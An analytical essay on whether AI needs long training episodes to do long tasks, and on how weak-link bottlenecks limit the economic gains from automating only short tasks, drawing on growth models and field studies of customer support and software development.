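A constant 10% risk every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Someone who had learned to judge five-year risks accurately could therefore make a reasonable 25-year forecast if the risk stayed about the same.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The nuclear result depends on three countries and the judgements of 15 specialists, 4 in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group. The answers were quick guesses, and 65% of them were zero. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the specialists' success might be a fluke. Older forecasts can't easily settle the matter because many are too vague to check, as Open Philanthropy points out. Choosing a research project is also harder in one respect, because the scientist has to think of the candidates as well as rank them.

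### What this could mean for AI

People may need few complete attempts at long projects because these projects mostly use skills they have already learned on shorter ones. AI Futures Project defended this view in 2025 with the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years. He worked in stages, such as programming the website, raising money and hiring staff, and changed his plans when something failed. On this account, he needed many ordinary skills and the ability to learn new ones, combine them and decide which to use, rather than a special skill for running twenty-year projects.

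The group therefore expects a model to need more new skills to get from one-second to one-day tasks than from one-year to 100,000-year tasks. If so, a model trained on short tasks, including planning and correcting mistakes, could manage projects of almost any length. The nurses and the nuclear specialists fit this view, since both made good judgements without many complete long episodes to learn from. Zuckerberg is weaker evidence because he is famous for having succeeded. Thousands of other founders also worked on one stage at a time, and most of their companies failed.

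The alternative is that human experts need few complete attempts only because evolution has already done much of the training. AI Futures Project makes this argument too. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years on long tasks such as finding mates and avoiding predators, and we inherit the results. We also learn from fewer examples than neural networks do. By adulthood, most people have some experience of fairly long tasks, such as writing term papers and maintaining friendships. Cotra's 2020 case for long training episodes rested on a similar view of evolution.

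*Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* applies the idea to science. It suggests that first guesses like those behind Newton's gravity and Mendel's genes probably rely on innate abilities of perception and reasoning. It also describes DeepLog, a program that can guess an algorithm from a single example. DeepLog's error rates were consistent with mathematical limits for a learner that starts with assumptions about which answers are likely. One example can be enough if those assumptions are good, and they came from programmers in DeepLog's case and from evolution in people's.

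The two views can both be true of humans. Evolution may have given people a general ability to learn, which they then use to build long projects out of short skills. The disagreement is about what AI developers would have to provide. Long episodes may be unnecessary if short training can produce that general ability. Otherwise, developers will need long episodes or some other way to produce it.

Human writing might be one such way. People have described how they planned projects, what went wrong and why they gave up, and a model trained on those descriptions may get some of the benefit of human experience without repeating it. It wouldn't get everything, because experts leave out what they can't explain. The nurses' knowledge reached the training programme only after researchers questioned them about individual babies.

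An experiment with AI could settle this, but studying more human experts can't, because they all have both an evolved brain and years of practice on short tasks. Developers could train three otherwise identical models with the same total computation, limiting training episodes to a minute for one, an hour for another and a day for the third. Each model would then do a series of week-long research projects in an invented field, where remembered facts would be little help, and would get a score only at the end of each project.

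If short training is enough, the model trained on one-minute episodes should do about as well as the others and improve from one project to the next. If long experience is necessary, that model should do much worse than the one trained on day-long episodes. If all three fail, the result will be harder to interpret, because a day might still be too short or the models might lack something else.

A comparison with people would show how quickly a good learner can improve in such a field, but the researchers would have to pay participants enough to finish. AI Futures Project notes that people in METR's experiments technically had a time horizon of only about an hour, because many gave up on tasks they couldn't solve quickly.

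Even a clear success for the model trained on one-minute episodes would not show that evolution's long training was unnecessary, because the model would still have learned from human writing. But developers already have that writing, so to estimate their training costs, they only need to know whether they can now do without the long episodes.

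## An economy where only short tasks are automated

Developers would have less reason to train AI on long tasks if AI that did only short ones were valuable enough. Cotra guessed in 2020 that models trained on short-horizon problems, with methods much like those of the time, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people are paid for. She thought this was probably true whether the work was measured by hours, wages or value. Her examples included customer service, routine programming, booking appointments, tracking down citations, and factory work such as tying knots and gluing. Such work consists of short, repetitive tasks, with either plenty of examples for a model to imitate or a setting for it to practise in.

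Even if the true share were exactly 5%, automating it would fall far short of her bar for transformative AI. That bar is a tenfold rise in the world economy's growth rate, from the usual 3% or so a year to about 30%. If AI did 5% of all work instantly, and people spent the time saved on the other 95%, output would rise by about 5.3%, which is less than two years of ordinary growth.

For a more demanding test, we can assume that AI does every task with quick feedback and people do the rest. The result depends on how much work is left for people and how much that work limits everything else.

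### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI does eight of them ten times faster. The eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other two stay the same, so the job takes 2.8 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the job would still take two hours, which is only 5 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*),

where *p* is the share of the job that AI does and *k* is how many times faster it does that share.

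| Share that AI does | Whole job, if AI is 10 times faster | Whole job, if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times faster | 1.05 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Once AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, giving it another tenth of the job helps more than making it infinitely fast.

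A fivefold speed-up is also different from a fivefold growth rate. An economy that became five times as productive could grow by 30% a year for about six years. It would then go back to ordinary growth, unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

The formula treats all the remaining time as work, but some of it may be waiting. If AI reduced a four-year search for a drug to nothing and left eight years of trials unchanged, each drug would reach patients in eight years instead of twelve. The number of new drugs per year could rise by much more than the 50% this speedup suggests, because companies can run many trials at once if they have the patients, doctors and money. Unlike waiting, a task limits the number of projects if it takes up the working hours of people who are in short supply.

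### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. It models production as many tasks that are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the others. For example, a restaurant with a hundred cooks and one waiter serves few meals. The scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit output.

How tightly they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu estimated for computation and labour in AI research. Here it measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, people use more of a task that becomes cheaper but spend a smaller share of their money on it.

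Farming is the usual example of an elasticity below 1. As farms became far more productive, farming's share of the economy shrank towards zero. William Baumol described how spending shifts towards sectors where productivity rises slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's "cost disease". Aghion and colleagues infer that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, the economy automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People end up doing a tiny share of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, and growth never accelerates.

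Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this, with an elasticity σ of 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). For software, about 2% of the American economy, the gain is less than 1%. For all the paid work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, it is about 19%. (They print 18%.)

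These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over add nothing afterwards. In an economy where labour is the only input, the power would be 1/(1 − σ) if they instead did the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them.

| Share of the economy that AI perfects | Output if other tasks' output stays fixed | Output if the freed workers do the other tasks |
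|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 5% | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

Real workers also need buildings and equipment. If these made up a third of the economy and didn't grow, the 1.8 in the table would fall to about 1.5.

Which column is more realistic depends on which tasks are left for people. A former call-centre worker might learn to care for patients within months. But people learn tasks with long feedback loops slowly, because they get few complete attempts. If only those tasks are left, millions of extra workers may add little for years.

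An economy that grows 30% a year for a decade ends up almost 14 times as large. By these formulas, AI would have to perfect about 84% of all tasks to produce that growth if the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks, and 99.8% if they didn't. Automating short tasks alone could therefore meet Cotra's bar for a while, but only if nearly all tasks are short.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.75, perfecting the computer-based third of the economy would more than triple output even if the freed workers did nothing. Jones and Tonetti defend 0.3 with studies of how far capital can replace labour, nearly all of which find an elasticity below 1. They also point out that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is good evidence about the past, but if AI were abundant, people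 might find ways around a scarce task that they previously had no reason to look for.

### How fast growth could accelerate

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation also speeds up invention, which leads to more automation. To set the model's starting point, they had ChatGPT estimate how much of each industry's work machines had done in past years, a method they call "heroic". In their simulations, if AI continues the general pattern since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

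An economy where people permanently keep the long tasks is that exception. Its growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The slowdown could take a long time to notice, because in the slower simulation growth looks the same with or without permanently human tasks for about 75 years.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor agrees with much of this but expects automation to come sooner, with growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the fastest scenario the post attributes to Jones, growth reaches 13% by then, a figure that evidently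 comes from another version of the paper. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers comes from how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

### Evidence from customer support and software

Customer support should be one of the easiest jobs for AI to help with, since its tasks are short. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support staff an AI assistant in stages. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Less skilled workers gained more, perhaps because the assistant passed on the methods of more skilled ones.

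*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it did not make customers less likely to contact customer service again within three days. So even in customer service, the quickest feedback can improve while a slightly slower measure of whether the problem was solved does not. In both studies the AI helped human staff, so neither shows what would happen if it replaced them.

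Software provides more evidence about bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been accepted. In records for 802 developers, the average active developer went from 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

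AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that a developer's output after adopting AI was 1.46 times what it was before, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers use the tools more.

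By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and people struggled to check them all. The number of pull requests had tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had risen by only half. The company responded mainly by automating reviews too. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring. But code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later, and the study covers less than a year after the goal was set.

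*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to compare how much code they wrote with how much software they released. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by as much as 180%. MIT Sloan reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, although the trade publication LeadDev puts the increase in releases at 20%. The study also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

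The bottleneck formula can reproduce the figures for commits and releases. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only about 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the figures, not measured, but Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by estimating the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort. Their estimate of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. The flat use of apps suggests a different limit, which is the time people have to spend on them.

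These studies show weak links, but they don't show that long feedback loops caused them. A reviewer can usually check a code change within hours or days, and the company in He's study automated much of that work within months. Some current bottlenecks are therefore short tasks that AI hasn't taken over yet, so we can't use the coding studies to estimate how much long tasks would hold back an economy in which AI did all the short ones.

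### Automating only AI research

One reply is Cotra's 2022 argument that AI only has to automate AI research at first, because the resulting systems could automate the rest. In her example, a tenfold speed-up cuts the wait for an AI scientist from ten years to one.

To get that speed-up, people could do at most 10% of the research, even if AI did the rest instantly. If they did 20%, perhaps because only they could choose expensive experiments well, research would go at most five times as fast, which could still cut ten years of research to two. The argument can hold without AI that does long tasks from the start, provided short tasks make up most of AI research and a shortage of computation for experiments doesn't slow it down.

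In Eth and Davidson's scenario, the intelligence explosion begins with a more capable system, one that can replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. They expect that companies could soon run far more of these AI researchers than there are leading human ones. An AI that could do only short tasks would not qualify, because some of the researchers it would have to replace run projects with long feedback loops.

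The coding studies give little support for a tenfold speed-up from short tasks alone. Commits nearly tripled, but the amount of finished software rose much less. AI companies might get a larger speed-up by reorganising their research around AI, and future models will probably take over more of the work. Even if research sped up tenfold, the resulting AI would still have to learn the remaining long tasks, perhaps by learning much more from each slow result than people do.

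### Automating most of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from automating research. Jones and Tonetti's history of American business fits this view. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. The figure falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1, and it depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Still, it suggests that automating new tasks has mattered much more than improving the machines already in use.

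Broad automation of short tasks could be extremely valuable without being transformative in Cotra's sense. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the 19% gain from perfecting computer-based work would be worth $19 trillion a year, and a 50% gain would be worth $50 trillion. An AI company could make a great deal of money without automating tasks that have long feedback loops. But if the gain took ten years to arrive, it would add only about 2 to 4 percentage points to annual growth.

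It is also unclear how much of the remaining work would have long feedback loops. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but an electrician can test a circuit immediately. Even with good training feedback, AI might struggle with this work because it requires a capable robot or because customers want a person. If so, long feedback loops would be only one of several weak links, and overcoming them would not be enough to cause explosive growth.

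Nobody has measured what share of the economy consists of long-loop tasks, and today's wages would be a poor guide to how much those tasks would matter once short ones were automated. If AI made short tasks nearly free, people would spend a growing share of their income on whatever was still scarce. Strategic decisions that now account for a tiny part of a company's costs could then account for much of them.

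### Splitting long jobs into short tasks

People might not have to keep doing the long tasks if AI systems could divide them into short ones. As Cotra noted in 2026, human organisations already divide projects that take years of labour. The extra work this creates depends on how much each worker has to learn before being useful.

Suppose a series of workers share a project that needs 2,000 hours of useful work. Each spends ten hours reading about what the previous workers did and writing notes for the next.

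| Time per worker | Useful hours per worker | Number of workers | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hours | 390 | about 5 | about 2,050 |
| 40 hours | 30 | 67 | about 2,700 |
| 20 hours | 10 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 11 hours | 1 | 2,000 | 22,000 |

Splitting the project into week-long pieces adds about a third to the labour. Splitting it into 11-hour pieces multiplies the labour by 11, and if the pieces were 10 hours or shorter, nobody would get anything done.

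A person needs about ten hours to read 126,000 words. A model can process them in far less time, so a company could hand work from one AI to another far more often than it could between people. This helps only if earlier workers wrote down what the next one needs. Consistent with this, He et al. found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody recorded. However, the newer codebases also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

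Mistakes are another problem with splitting a long task. If each of the 67 one-week pieces has a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all are right is only about 3%. If checks catch and correct nine in ten mistakes, that chance rises to about 71%. Splitting therefore works best for software that automatic tests can check, which is where AI has already completed the longest projects.

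Checking each short task doesn't show whether the overall plan was good. A drug company could divide its search for a new drug into thousands of short tasks, do every one correctly, and still learn years later that it had chosen the wrong target.
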